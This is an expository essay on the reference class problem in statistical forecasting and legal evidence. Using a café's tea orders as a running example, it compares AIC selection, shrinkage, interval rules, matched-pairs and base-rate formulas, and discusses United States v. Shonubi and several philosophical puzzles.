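A forecaster can get a misleadingly good AIC by choosing the candidates after looking at the results. Suppose the owner sees the counts and then announces a theory that exactly 55% of evening students and exactly 60.07% of other evening visitors order tea. The theory fits as well as the model that estimated both figures, but it has no adjustable quantities and so carries no penalty. Its AIC will therefore always be better than that model's. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober described this in 1994 as the sub-family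 problem.

Fatollahi and Alishahi argue that weighing fit against simplicity is reliable only if the forecaster has a reason, independent of the current data, for considering each candidate. If another café had published the figure of 55% before the owner counted anything, she could test it without a penalty, and a close match would be good evidence for it. If she took the figure from her own record, its match with that record would be no evidence for it.

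They also warn against considering too many candidates, even if the forecaster wrote the list in advance. The AIC accepts more chance patterns than the usual 5% threshold does, because a split by an irrelevant attribute gains more than 2 about 16% of the time. If the owner tries 100 such attributes and reports only the best one, its score does not show that she tried the other 99.

This is a serious problem for Cheng's proposal, because lawyers choose their classes to win, usually after seeing the figures. The AIC adds a penalty for the frequencies in the class that a lawyer presents, but not for the classes that the lawyer tried and dropped, so the better score may only reflect which side tried more classes. To guard against this, a court could ask each side to name the attributes that define its class before seeing the outcomes, or test both classes on new data.

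### Shrinkage

So far the owner has had to either merge the 20 students with a larger class or treat them separately. She can also do something in between. Shrinkage means pulling an estimate from few observations towards the average of a larger class:

forecast = n/(n + k) × (narrow frequency) + k/(n + k) × (broad frequency)

Here n is the number of people in the narrow class, and k sets how much weight the broad class gets. The estimate is the same as if the owner had also seen k imaginary members of the narrow class who ordered tea at the broad class's rate. With k = 20 and evening visitors as the broad class, she adds 20 imaginary customers, 12 of whom order tea. That makes 23 teas in 40 orders, or 0.575. Setting k to 0 treats the 20 real customers as a separate class, and a very large k amounts to merging them with the broad class.

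| Class towards which the owner shrinks | Its frequency | Forecast with k = 5 | With k = 20 | With k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.34 |
| All customers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Evening visitors | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.575 | 0.59 |

The owner still has to choose a class to shrink towards, but the choice matters less. With k = 20 the forecasts run from 0.425 to 0.575, a range half as wide as 0.30 to 0.60. The best single guess is still coffee under the first two forecasts and tea under the third. But all three forecasts are now above one third, so she should start the pot of tea early whichever class she chooses. If she had 200 evening students with the same 55% share, the three forecasts would lie between 0.53 and 0.55.

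The right k depends on how much narrow classes usually differ from the larger class around them. If groups such as evening nurses and evening pensioners typically order tea at rates about 20 percentage points from the evening average, k should be about 5. If the typical difference is 11 points, k should be about 20, and if the difference is 5 points, k should be about 100. An owner with records of many such groups can estimate this difference after allowing for sampling error, but she has to guess if she has records of only one.

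### A precise broad figure and a vague narrow one

Philosophers describe the same difficulty as a conflict between narrowness and precision. *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (Wallmann, 2017) gives the example of Roland, a 32-year-old Austrian man. We know that 27.3% of Austrian men smoke, but only that between 20% and 50% of those aged 32 do.

Under Kyburg's rule, the narrower class's range replaces the broader class's figure only if the range excludes that figure. The range here, 20% to 50%, includes 27.3%, so the probability that Roland smokes is 0.273.

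Kyburg and Choh Man Teng also give a procedure for choosing among several classes. Two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other. The forecaster starts with the narrowest class and discards any broader class whose range conflicts with its range. She repeats this with the next narrowest class that remains, then uses the most precise range left. For Ana, the evening students' range of 0.34 to 0.74 conflicts with the students' range of 0.28 to 0.32, so the owner discards the class of students. The evening visitors' range of 0.575 to 0.625 conflicts with the range for all customers, 0.39 to 0.41, so the owner discards the class of all customers too. The evening visitors' range is more precise than the evening students' range, which contains it, so the probability for Ana is between 0.575 and 0.625.

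Wallmann objects that tiny changes in the data can produce large changes in the result. If the narrow range is 0.20 to 0.60, a broad figure of 0.20 gives an answer of 0.20, but a broad figure of 0.19 lies outside the range, so the answer becomes the whole range. The AIC has a similar flaw, since one or two orders can decide whether the 20 students are grouped with the evening visitors. Under shrinkage, one more order changes the forecast only slightly.

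Wallmann also objects that the rules ignore where in the range the broad figure lies. He borrows an example from an earlier critic, Stone. A company orders balls for its urns, 51% of them red and the rest black. The share of red in its Taiwan division is somewhere between 1% and 52%. Someone draws a ball from a Taiwan urn, and you win if you guess its colour. Under Kyburg and Teng's rules the probability of red is 0.51, so you should guess red. Stone and Wallmann would guess black, because nearly all of the range lies below one half. They seem right, unless you know something about the Taiwan division that makes the top of the range likely.

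Thorn would use the expected frequency, calculated as if the narrow class were a random selection from the broad one. Wallmann tests this on Bill's army company, where a quarter of the soldiers are non-commissioned officers. The test tries other possible shares of these officers in the command unit of ten. If the unit's share is either 20% or 40%, the expected frequency is about 0.27. If it is either 20% or 60%, the expected frequency falls to 0.22, even though one of the possible shares is higher.

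That fall isn't absurd in itself, because a random group of ten is much less likely to contain six of these officers than four. Wallmann's better argument is that the method gives the broad figure too much weight. If the share is either 20% or 70%, Thorn's method makes 20% about 156 times as likely as 70%. The effect is stronger with larger groups. Among random groups of 100 from a battalion of 1,000 with the same overall share, 95% have a share between 17% and 33%. Data from the unit itself would hardly change a forecast based on such a narrow range.

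Real reference classes differ more than random groups do, because people choose attributes that they think affect the outcome. Smoking rates in the United States, for example, vary a great deal with age, education and poverty. Wallmann would therefore start from the spread of frequencies among the narrow classes that people use, which he calls the natural distribution. The forecaster then updates this distribution by Bayes's rule with a sample from the narrow class, and takes the average of the updated distribution as the estimate. If the natural distribution is a beta distribution, the shrinkage formula gives the same estimate, with a smaller k where narrow classes differ more.

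Finding 14 smokers in a sample of 40 could give a range of roughly 20% to 50% for Roland's age group. With k = 20, the forecast for Roland is 0.32, between the sample's 0.35 and the 0.273 for Austrian men. Thorn's method would give almost exactly 0.273 if the age group is large. Wallmann's answer makes better use of the sample, but he leaves finding the natural distribution to further research, so a forecaster who follows him still has to estimate k.

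A more cautious method, which Wallmann attributes to Williamson, is designed to limit the worst possible loss rather than to be accurate on average. The forecaster picks the value closest to one half within the range that the data allow. If the forecaster uses only the 20 evening students, this gives Ana a probability of 0.5. That protects the owner against being confidently wrong, but it doesn't use the other 9,980 orders.

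### United States v. Shonubi

Charles Shonubi, the smuggler in Franklin's main example, arrived at Kennedy Airport from Lagos on 10 December 1991. An X-ray showed objects in his digestive tract, and over two days in detention he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him of importing the heroin and of possessing it with intent to distribute. Newman (1997) describes the case in an opinion for the federal appeals court, *United States of America, Appellee, v. Charles O. Shonubi, Defendant-Appellant*.

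The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips since September 1990. Nobody had charged him with these, but under the federal sentencing guidelines they counted as if he had been convicted of them. His sentence depended on the total weight of heroin from all eight trips, and nobody knew how much he had carried on the first seven. Weinstein multiplied the weight of the last load by eight, which gave 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The range for the last load alone was 78 to 97 months.

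In 1993 the appeals court accepted the finding of eight trips but not the multiplication. It demanded "specific evidence" of the quantities, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony, and sent the case back. It also required a longer sentence because Shonubi had lied at his trial.

Weinstein then held a long hearing with expert statisticians. He obtained the weights of the loads found on 117 other Nigerians who had swallowed heroin and were arrested at the airport in the same period. David Boyum, the government's expert, calculated an average of 432.1 grams. He also had a computer draw seven of the 117 weights at random 100,000 times, and concluded there was a 75% chance that Shonubi's seven earlier loads totaled more than 2,712.6 grams.

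David Schum, a court-appointed expert, divided a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons and imagined swallowing them. He concluded that couriers must learn to carry more with practice. He assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest of the 117 loads and worked up to 427.4 grams, either steadily or more slowly. Weinstein made his own estimate by multiplying a cautious weight for each trip by the probability that Shonubi had carried heroin on it.

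| Method | Estimated total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Average of the 117 couriers for each earlier trip, plus the last load | 3,452 grams |
| Last load multiplied by eight | 3,419 grams |
| Weinstein's own estimate | 2,110 grams |
| Steady increase from the smallest recorded load | 1,930 grams |
| Slower increase from the smallest recorded load | 1,479 grams |

The highest and lowest estimates use the same reference class. They differ because averaging treats Shonubi's earlier trips like a random selection of other couriers' trips, while Schum treated them as a beginner's trips. Weinstein also asked his fellow judges what they had learned from such cases. On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (likely), they rated the idea that couriers carry close to the maximum from the start 4.3 on average, and the idea that they begin with less 2.4.

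These differences affected the sentence because the guidelines had a threshold at 3,000 grams. In a 177-page opinion, Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With the increase for perjury, the sentencing range was the same as before, and he again imposed 151 months.

The appeals court overturned the sentence a second time in 1997. Newman wrote that the evidence had to concern Shonubi's own conduct, and the records of the 117 couriers showed only what other people had done. Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an extrapolation, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and multiplied the average by 103. Newman replied that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, that it concerned the crime the jury had convicted him of, and that it came from his own balloons.

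Michael Finkelstein, the defence's expert, also saw a statistical difference. The chemist had picked the four balloons at random from the 103, but the last trip was not a random pick from the eight, and the 117 couriers were not a random sample of all couriers. Something could therefore have made the loads on that trip, or those couriers' loads, different from the ones Shonubi carried earlier. This is a better reason than Newman's for doubting the estimate's accuracy. Data on other people can be a good guide to one person only if those people are comparable to that person.

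The court wanted evidence about the seven trips themselves. Evidence about Shonubi was not enough if it came from another trip, and the court had refused to multiply the amount he carried on his last one. Newman accepted that statistics might help a judge assess specific evidence once the government had produced some, but he refused to give the government a third chance to find any.

Weinstein then sentenced Shonubi to 97 months. In *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein, 1997), he called the shorter sentence just but the reasoning behind it dubious. Under the federal rules, evidence is relevant if it changes the probability of a fact that matters to the case, and there is no special category of "specific" evidence. He thought the appeals court could instead have held that no judge could rationally reach his estimate from the evidence. He also accepted that lawmakers may demand stronger proof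 for policy reasons, as the American Constitution does by requiring two witnesses to the same act, or a confession in open court, for a treason conviction.

Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends the rule on similar grounds. He argues that the decision to have such a rule is political and rests on values such as personal autonomy and dignity. He discusses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers have no tickets or witnesses to show who paid. For any one spectator, the probability of not having paid is 0.501, just over the level many lawyers consider sufficient in a civil case. The organisers could therefore sue all 1,000 and win every time, although 499 had paid.

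Kotsoglou thinks this reasoning leads to a contradiction. The probabilities are consistent, because giving each spectator a probability of 0.501 correctly implies that 501 people didn't pay. The contradiction arises when a court turns each probability into a finding that the spectator didn't pay. His argument from values is stronger. A café owner can tolerate a few wasted pots of tea, but a court must answer to each person it punishes, and it may reasonably refuse to lengthen someone's sentence because of what other people carried.

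### Judgement and formal models

Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, argue more broadly that statistical models of evidence do much less to explain its value in law than their builders assume. They examine attempts to put numbers on carpet fibres, infidelity, DNA matches and evidence about a witness's character. In the DNA case, an expert may testify to the probability that a random person would match the crime-scene sample, but, as Cheng notes, that probability can differ depending on whether the class is all human beings, the defendant's ethnic group or the residents of one city. Allen and Pardo hold that people can settle which class is better only by argument and, in the end, by judgement.

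Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis. He says a witness can choose a class for the jury to use, and a judge or scholar can choose one to assess an inference. He also rejects Allen and Pardo's claim that researchers had assumed every item of evidence has a single correct class that anyone can find without judgement. Rhee (2007), in *Probability, Policy and the Problem of Reference Class*, is closer to Allen and Pardo's view and calls the apparent objectivity of probabilities based on reference classes illusory.

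Allen and Pardo are right that no formula removes the need for judgement. The AIC can rank only the classes that someone has proposed, and shrinkage requires someone to choose k and a class to shrink towards. But Nance's conclusion seems better, because a formal model at least makes the judgement visible. Once Schum had written down his assumption that couriers start small, Weinstein could ask his colleagues whether they believed it, and most did not think it likely.

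## Combining classes that give conflicting forecasts

A forecaster often has no record of people who share both relevant attributes. Suppose the café's owner had counted tea orders among students and among evening visitors, but had never noted which customers were both. She would know that 30% of students, 60% of evening visitors and 40% of all customers order tea, but she would have no figure for evening students to shrink towards a broader average.

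By themselves, the figures for students and evening visitors don't limit the share of tea drinkers among people who are both. If the café has 20 evening students, the owner's totals could be the same whether all of them order tea or none do. Reichenbach's advice to make no judgement and to collect data on people in both classes suits an owner who can spend a month counting. But if Ana is already walking towards the counter, the owner has to decide now whether to start a pot of tea.

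Kyburg and Teng allow a weaker conclusion, that the probability lies somewhere in the smallest interval containing both frequencies. For Ana, that interval runs from 0.30 to 0.60. Starting the pot early pays if the probability of tea is above one third, so the interval includes probabilities that favor each choice. A cautious owner can still use it to compare the risks. Starting early costs her at most 10 cents more on average than waiting, if the true probability is 0.30, while waiting could cost her as much as 80 cents more, if it is 0.60, so she risks less by starting early.

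Thorn calls the interval arguably ad hoc, and the true share may lie outside it. For example, two symptoms that each make a disease fairly likely may together make it very likely.

### Matched pairs

Thorn argued in 2019 that the forecaster can do better than an interval. His method counts pairs of one student and one evening visitor instead of single customers. From the 3,000,000 possible pairs of 2,000 students and 1,500 evening visitors, the owner keeps only those in which both people order the same drink. The 600 students and 900 evening visitors who order tea form 540,000 pairs, and the 1,400 students and 600 evening visitors who order coffee form 840,000. Tea therefore accounts for 540,000 of the 1,380,000 remaining pairs, or 0.39.

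The sizes of the classes cancel out. If r₁ and r₂ are the two frequencies, the share of tea among the matched pairs is:

forecast = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

A pair may contain the same person twice, so Ana can be paired with herself. This is a matched pair because she is both a student and an evening visitor, and both members of the pair order the same drink. Direct inference from the class of matched pairs then gives a probability of 0.39 that she orders tea.

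Thorn justifies using this class by the usual preference for narrower classes. Every matched pair has a student in first place and an evening visitor in second place, but not every pair with a student in first place is matched, so by his definition the class of matched pairs is narrower than either of the original two. The class of evening students is narrower still, and its frequency, if known, would override the one for matched pairs.

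He also offers four properties of the formula as evidence that its answers are reasonable.

| Property | Condition on the two frequencies | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | They add up to 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.60 give 0.50 |
| Asymmetry | They add up to more than 1 | Above 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.70 give 0.61 |
| Balance | One of them is 0.5 | Equal to the other | 0.50 and 0.70 give 0.70 |
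| Synergy | Both are above 0.5 and below 1 | Above both | 0.60 and 0.70 give 0.78 |

Thorn regards Symmetry as more or less beyond doubt, but concedes that someone could doubt Balance. On Synergy, he directly disagrees with Kyburg and Teng, who would keep the last forecast between 0.60 and 0.70.

A referee of Thorn's paper noticed that the same trick works with triples. The owner could take two students and one evening visitor who all order the same drink. Tea is the drink in only 0.22 of these triples, which form a narrower class than the matched pairs. Thorn replies that a still narrower class of triples, in which one person fills two places, restores the original answer. But someone could then use groups of four, and so on without end, so he sets an upper limit on group size.

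He admits that he knows of no direct and compelling argument for such a limit, but he argues indirectly that without one, every direct inference would be defeated. If the owner pairs students with other students and keeps only the matched pairs, the frequency of tea among students appears to fall from 0.30 to 0.16, even though she has learned nothing new about them.

It seems at least as likely that the pairs themselves are the problem. If there are 20 evening students, only 20 of the 1,380,000 matched pairs contain one person twice, and the owner knows that Ana's is one of them. Her pair has to match, while pairs of different people match by coincidence. Direct inference treats a person like any other member of the class, so the owner has good reason not to apply the figure of 0.39 to Ana.

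### Counting the base rate only once

The matched-pairs formula also ignores the base rate of 0.40, and this matters more. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds of tea are 3/7 among students and 3/2 among evening visitors. The formula multiplies them, which gives odds of 9/14, or a probability of 0.39. Most customers prefer coffee, which already lowers the odds of tea in both classes, so multiplying the odds counts that preference twice.

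Dividing by the odds in the whole population removes the extra count:

forecast odds = (odds in one class × odds in the other) / odds in the population

The population odds are 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. The forecast odds for Ana are therefore (3/7 × 3/2) / (2/3) = 27/28, which is a probability of 0.49.

This version follows from Bayes's rule and one assumption. By Bayes's rule, the odds of tea among people with an attribute are the population odds multiplied by the ratio of the share of tea drinkers who have the attribute to the share of coffee drinkers who have it. That ratio is 0.15/0.233 for being a student and 0.225/0.10 for coming in the evening. The assumption is that the two attributes are independent among tea drinkers and among coffee drinkers, so a tea-drinking student, for example, is as likely to come in the evening as any other tea drinker. The ratio for both attributes is then the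 product of the two ratios. Each ratio equals the odds in its class divided by the population odds, and substituting these gives the formula above.

The same assumption lets the owner estimate how many customers of each kind there are.

| | Tea drinkers | Coffee drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Students | 600 (15%) | 1,400 (23.3%) |
| Evening visitors | 900 (22.5%) | 600 (10%) |
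| Both, if independent | 135 | 140 |

Of the 275 evening students in the bottom row, 135 order tea, which is again 0.49.

The two formulas agree only if the base rate is one half, so that the population odds are 1. At any other base rate, the matched-pairs formula changes the forecast even when an attribute is irrelevant. Customers with odd receipt numbers, for example, presumably order tea 40% of the time, like everyone else. If the owner combines this class with students, the matched-pairs formula lowers the forecast from 0.30 to 0.22. Another irrelevant attribute lowers it to 0.16, and enough of them would make her nearly certain that every student wants coffee. The base-rate formula leaves the forecast at 0.30 however many she adds.

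The example also casts doubt on Symmetry. The frequency is 0.60 among evening visitors and 0.40 among customers with odd receipt numbers, so by Symmetry the forecast for someone in both classes should be 0.50. But the receipt number is no evidence either way, and the owner should stay at 0.60. Synergy fails too if the base rate is high enough. In a café where 80% of customers order tea, belonging to a class where 60% or 70% do is evidence for coffee, and the base-rate formula combines the two classes into a forecast of 0.47 for tea.

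Thorn could answer that anyone who knows receipt numbers are irrelevant already knows something about the people in both classes, so his formula no longer applies. That answer would defend the formula in this example, but an owner who knows the base rate can already see that 0.40 is the café's average.

The independence assumption is also questionable. It implies 275 evening students, but the café's full record has only 20, so students avoid the evening. The formula still works if tea-drinking and coffee-drinking students avoid it equally strongly, because the 135 and the 140 then shrink by the same factor and the share stays at 0.49. That would mean about ten tea orders from the 20 students, and the full record has 11. But if the students who come in the evening are there to revise and want coffee to stay awake, 0.49 will be too high, and the owner can't discover this from her separate totals.

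### Which population supplies the base rate

Pollock reached the base-rate formula by another route. As Thorn reconstructs his 2011 argument, Pollock considers every way of choosing three sets of objects, one to stand for the outcome and two for the competing classes, that have the same frequencies as the case in hand. When the population is very large, nearly all of these choices have almost the same frequency of the outcome in the overlap. If b is the base rate, that frequency is:

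r₁r₂(1 − b) / (r₁r₂(1 − b) + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)b)

This is the base-rate formula written in probabilities instead of odds.

Thorn objects that Pollock's argument justifies too much certainty. With class frequencies of 0.40 and 0.60 and a base rate of 0.50, Pollock would be virtually certain that the frequency in the overlap is very close to 0.50. The objection is fair because real classes vary much more than sets picked at random, as Wallmann pointed out in reply to Thorn. The formula may give a sensible forecast, but it gives no reason to be certain of the frequency among evening students.

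Thorn's other objection concerns the population, which in Pollock's theory is the set of all objects. Hardly any objects are gun owners, since most aren't people. If a property had a base rate of 1% among all objects, and half the members of each of two classes had it, Pollock's formula would give a 0.99 probability that someone in both classes had it. Thorn finds such results peculiar and prefers to leave the base rate out.

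A better remedy is to choose a population in which the independence assumption is plausible. If the owner used everyone in a town of 100,000, of whom 10,000 are customers and 4,000 order tea at the café, the base rate would fall to 0.04, but her forecast for Ana would jump to 0.94. The independence assumption fails here because her two classes contain only customers, while most of the 96,000 people who don't order tea at the café never go there. If membership in the two classes were independent among those 96,000, only about nine people would belong to both, instead of the 140 in the table. The assumption is far more plausible among customers alone, so the owner should use their base rate. She therefore still has to choose a reference class, even though she has a formula for combining the others.

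*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1996) derived the matched-pairs formula for a special case more than twenty years before Thorn. Its "random worlds" method considers every way in which properties could be spread over a large population, keeps those that fit the known statistics, and treats them as equally likely. The paper proved that if only one person belongs to both classes, or very few people do, the probability for that person is r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)). Statisticians already knew this expression as Dempster's rule, a way of combining independent pieces of evidence.

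Their result assumes that nobody knows the base rate. In another of their examples, 10% of animals are birds and 20% of birds are black. The method then gives a probability of 0.47 that an animal called Clyde is black, because it assigns a probability of one half to any animal that isn't a bird. A forecaster who has no idea how common black animals are might accept one half, though she could as easily have started from one third if her vocabulary had three colours. The café's owner knows her base rate and has no reason to replace it with one half. For cases like hers, Bacchus and colleagues point to a result by the computer scientist Lokendra Shastri that uses the rate in the general population.

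Bacchus and colleagues also discuss Morgan, a Republican banker in a country where 20% of Republicans and 20% of bankers are pacifists. Kyburg's rule gives a probability of 0.20 that Morgan is a pacifist. Bacchus and colleagues treat the two figures as separate pieces of evidence against Morgan being a pacifist and get a lower probability, which would be 0.06 if few people are both Republicans and bankers. Under the base-rate formula, either answer could be right, depending on how common pacifism is in the whole population. If half of all people are pacifists, the answer is 0.06. If 20% are, neither class is informative, and the answer is 0.20. If only 5% are, pacifism is unusually common among both Republicans and bankers, and the answer rises to 0.54.

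### The Texan philosopher

Franklin quotes an extreme case from a 1957 book by the philosopher S. F. Barker. Jones is a Texan and a philosopher. Suppose 99% of Texans are millionaires but only 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Kyburg and Teng's interval runs from 0.01 to 0.99, which is little help in predicting whether Jones is a millionaire. The matched-pairs formula gives 0.50, because the two frequencies are equally far from one half.

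The odds of being a millionaire are 99 among Texans and 1/99 among philosophers, so their product is 1. If 10% of all people are millionaires, the population odds are 1/9. Dividing 1 by 1/9 gives odds of 9, or a probability of 0.90 that Jones is a millionaire.

A country of a million people, with 90,000 Texans and 10,000 philosophers, would have 100,000 millionaires, 89,100 of them Texans. If the 100 millionaire philosophers are as likely to be Texans as other millionaires are, about 89 of them are Texans. Only 900 of the 900,000 non-millionaires are Texans, so by the same assumption about ten of the 9,900 non-millionaire philosophers are Texans. That makes about 99 Texan philosophers, of whom about 89 are millionaires.

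With Barker's figures, the base-rate formula always gives one minus the base rate, so the rarer millionaires are in general, the more likely Jones is to be rich. If only 1% of all people are millionaires, for example, philosophers are as likely to be rich as people in general. Jones's being a philosopher is then no evidence against his being rich, and the forecast is the Texan figure of 0.99.

Franklin warns that when two classes conflict this sharply, any combination of their figures is unreliable, even if it happens to be correct. He thinks lawyers might then have to argue about whether being a Texan or being a philosopher is more relevant to wealth. They could start by comparing each class with the base rate of millionaires. If that rate is 10%, being a Texan multiplies the odds of being a millionaire by 891, while being a philosopher divides them by 11.

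His warning is still sound, because the answer depends on why Texans are rich. If the state pays every resident a share of its oil money, Texan philosophers receive it too, and nearly all of them could be millionaires. If Texans are rich because nearly all of them own oil companies but philosophers don't, then nearly all Texan philosophers could be poor. Either explanation fits Barker's percentages. A forecaster who knows which is true should give that knowledge more weight than either formula.

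### The Nixon diamond

Researchers in artificial intelligence have their own standard example, which Franklin traces to a 1981 paper by Raymond Reiter and Giovanni Criscuolo. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually aren't, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A diagram of the problem has Nixon at the bottom, Quakers and Republicans at the sides and pacifists at the top, so researchers call it the Nixon diamond.

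If the two statements are only rules of thumb without percentages, Bacchus and colleagues find that their method gives no definite answer, because the result depends on how close "usually" is to "always" in each statement. If the two are equally strong, the probability that Nixon is a pacifist is one half. If one has far fewer exceptions than the other, that statement alone determines the answer.

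When the forecasts are percentages, the formulas always produce an answer, but data on people who belong to both classes can overturn it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 Quakers and 200 of 1,000 Republicans are pacifists, and that 50 people are both Quakers and Republicans. The matched-pairs formula gives 0.50. If 20% of the whole population are pacifists, the base-rate formula gives 0.80. Then someone interviews all 50 Quaker Republicans and finds that five are pacifists. The frequency that applies to Nixon is now 0.10, far below both forecasts, perhaps because Quakers seldom join the party unless they have given up pacifism. The earlier figures would also have been consistent with all 50 being pacifists.

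Thorn accepts this, and says a good figure for the overlap should be used instead of his formula whenever the forecaster has one. The choice is easy with 50 complete interviews, but the café's 20 orders are only a sample. In *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies*, Thorn holds that even slight information about a narrower class overrides the figure for a broader one, though he would still use the broader figure to estimate the narrower one. The owner can do something similar by shrinking the 0.55 from her 20 evening students towards the formula's 0.49, instead of towards the average of a single class. If she gives the two equal weight, her forecast for Ana is 0.52.

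### Alfred and the gatecrashers

The last case is a variation on Cohen's rodeo puzzle. In *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, Bolinger argues that even if 95% of the spectators didn't pay, a court shouldn't assume that Alfred, one of them, didn't pay, because a mistake would seriously wrong him.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* quotes another version by Bolinger, in which Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout. Only ten of the 1,000 people at the rodeo paid. The crowd includes ten former scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. The probability that Alfred failed to pay is therefore 0.99 if we treat him as a spectator, 0.10 as a former scout and 0.33 as a Canadian. Bolinger concludes that we must first determine which of these classes is most relevant. The paper adds that there are no data on Canadian scouts,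 because Alfred is the only one.

If these figures are right, Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes 11, but only ten people paid altogether. At least one payer must therefore be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. We can conclude this without deciding which class is most relevant or having a separate record of Canadian scouts.

None of the methods of combining the two classes gives the correct probability that Alfred paid, which is 1. Kyburg and Teng's interval runs from 0.67 to 0.90, the matched-pairs formula gives 0.95, and the base-rate formula gives 0.999. Thorn can reply that he limits his formula to cases in which nobody can work out the frequency in the overlap from other information. A forecaster must then look for such information before using the formula.

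However, small changes to the facts would break the proof. If one more person had paid, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid could be 11 different people, and Alfred might not be one of them. If another of the three Canadians might also be a scout, the counts show only that at least half of the Canadian scouts paid.

Thorn gives a similar example. In a version with round numbers, 30 people each belong to at least one of two classes, and each class has 20 members, so ten people belong to both. Ten members of each class do X, and 20 of the 30 people do X overall. The total can reach 20 only if no one who does X belongs to both classes, so none of the ten people in both classes does X. The matched-pairs formula would give each of them a 0.50 probability of doing X, and the base-rate formula would give one third.

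Even when class sizes don't settle the answer, they can narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose the café's owner learned that 1,000 of her customers were evening students, but not what they ordered. Only 600 students order tea, so at most 600 of the 1,000 do. Only 600 evening visitors order coffee, so at least 400 of the 1,000 must order tea. The share who order tea is therefore between 0.40 and 0.60, which rules out the matched-pairs forecast of 0.39. If there were only 20 evening students, the same reasoning would not rule out any forecast.

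The maximum entropy method uses all such facts together. The forecaster picks the table of customers that matches the known totals and otherwise spreads people as evenly as possible. With the café's totals for students, evening visitors and tea orders, this gives the table with 135 tea drinkers and 140 coffee drinkers, so the forecast is 0.49, the same as the base-rate formula's. If the owner also knows that there are exactly 20 evening students, the forecast rises slightly, to 0.51. The even spreading is still an assumption, and it could be wrong about Ana. It doesn't affect the forecast for Alfred, because he paid in every table that fits the totals.

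## Weighing a person's own record against the group average

Suppose Ana becomes a regular and orders tea on three of her first four visits. Her own share, 0.75, is higher than that of any class in the café's table. But four visits are very few, and a customer who chooses tea on 40% of visits in the long run will order it on at least three of four visits about 18% of the time.

The owner can shrink Ana's share towards the average of a larger class, as she did with the share for the 20 evening students. If she starts from the base rate of 0.40 and sets k to 4, she adds four imaginary orders, 1.6 of them for tea, and the forecast is 4.6 teas in eight orders, or 0.575. If she sets k to 36, the forecast is 0.435. The best guess is tea when k is 4 and coffee when k is 36, so she needs a way to choose k.

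### How much customers differ from one another

For a personal record, k depends on how much the members of the class differ in their lasting tastes. Each customer has a long-run rate, the share of visits on which they would order tea if they kept coming indefinitely. If these rates follow a beta distribution with average m, their variance is m(1 − m)/(k + 1). With an average of 0.40, customers' rates typically lie about 22 percentage points from the average when k is 4 and about 8 points from it when k is 36.

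The café's original record can't show which value of k is right, because it has only one order from each customer. Its totals could arise because 40% of customers always order tea and the rest never do. One order would then reveal a customer's taste completely, and k would be zero. The totals would also fit if every customer chose tea on 40% of visits, in which case one order would reveal nothing about a customer and k would be infinite.

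Two orders from each customer would be enough to estimate k. Among customers who order tea the first time, the share who order it again is (1 + 0.4k)/(1 + k).

| | Customers differ widely (k = 4) | Customers are much alike (k = 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance of a customer's rate from 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Tea on the second visit, after tea on the first | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Tea on the second visit, after coffee on the first | 0.32 | 0.39 |
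| Forecast for Ana after three teas in four | 0.575 | 0.435 |

The value of k also determines whether a personal record is more useful than a group average. Forecasts that use n past orders from each customer lower the expected Brier score by V × n/(n + k), where V is the variance of customers' long-run rates. With k = 4, V is 0.048, and a single past order lowers the score from 0.2400 to 0.2304, slightly better than the 0.2318 the owner gets from knowing both student status and time of visit. Four past orders lower it to 0.2160.

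With k = 36, four past orders lower the score only to 0.2394. The owner would need about 23 orders from each customer to match the 0.2375 she gets by knowing who is a student. When people in a class are much alike, the differences between their short records are mostly due to luck.

### The starting class matters less as the record grows

The owner still has to choose a class to start from. If Ana goes on ordering tea three times in four, the forecasts with k = 4 are:

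| Starting class | No record | After 4 orders | After 36 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.705 |
| All customers | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0.715 |
| Evening visitors | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.735 |

With k = 4, the gap between the forecast that starts from students and the one that starts from evening visitors falls from 0.30 to 0.15 after four orders, and to 0.03 after 36. After n orders, the gap is k/(n + k) of its original size, so it halves once Ana has made k orders. Tea is the best guess after four orders whichever class the owner started from. If k were 36, the forecast after four orders would be 0.345 starting from students and 0.615 starting from evening visitors, and the gap would not halve until the thirty-sixth order.

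A long record makes the choice of starting class unimportant, but the record can itself be divided into reference classes. Suppose Ana ordered her one coffee in the morning and her three teas in the evening. To predict her order on another evening visit, the owner could count only the evening orders, which were three teas out of three. If the owner starts from evening visitors with k = 4, this raises the estimate for tea from 0.675 to 0.77. The evening record is more specific but has one fewer order, so the owner again has to choose between a narrow class and a broad one.

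The forecaster also has to choose which people to measure k on. If tastes differ more among students than among other customers, a student's own record deserves more weight.

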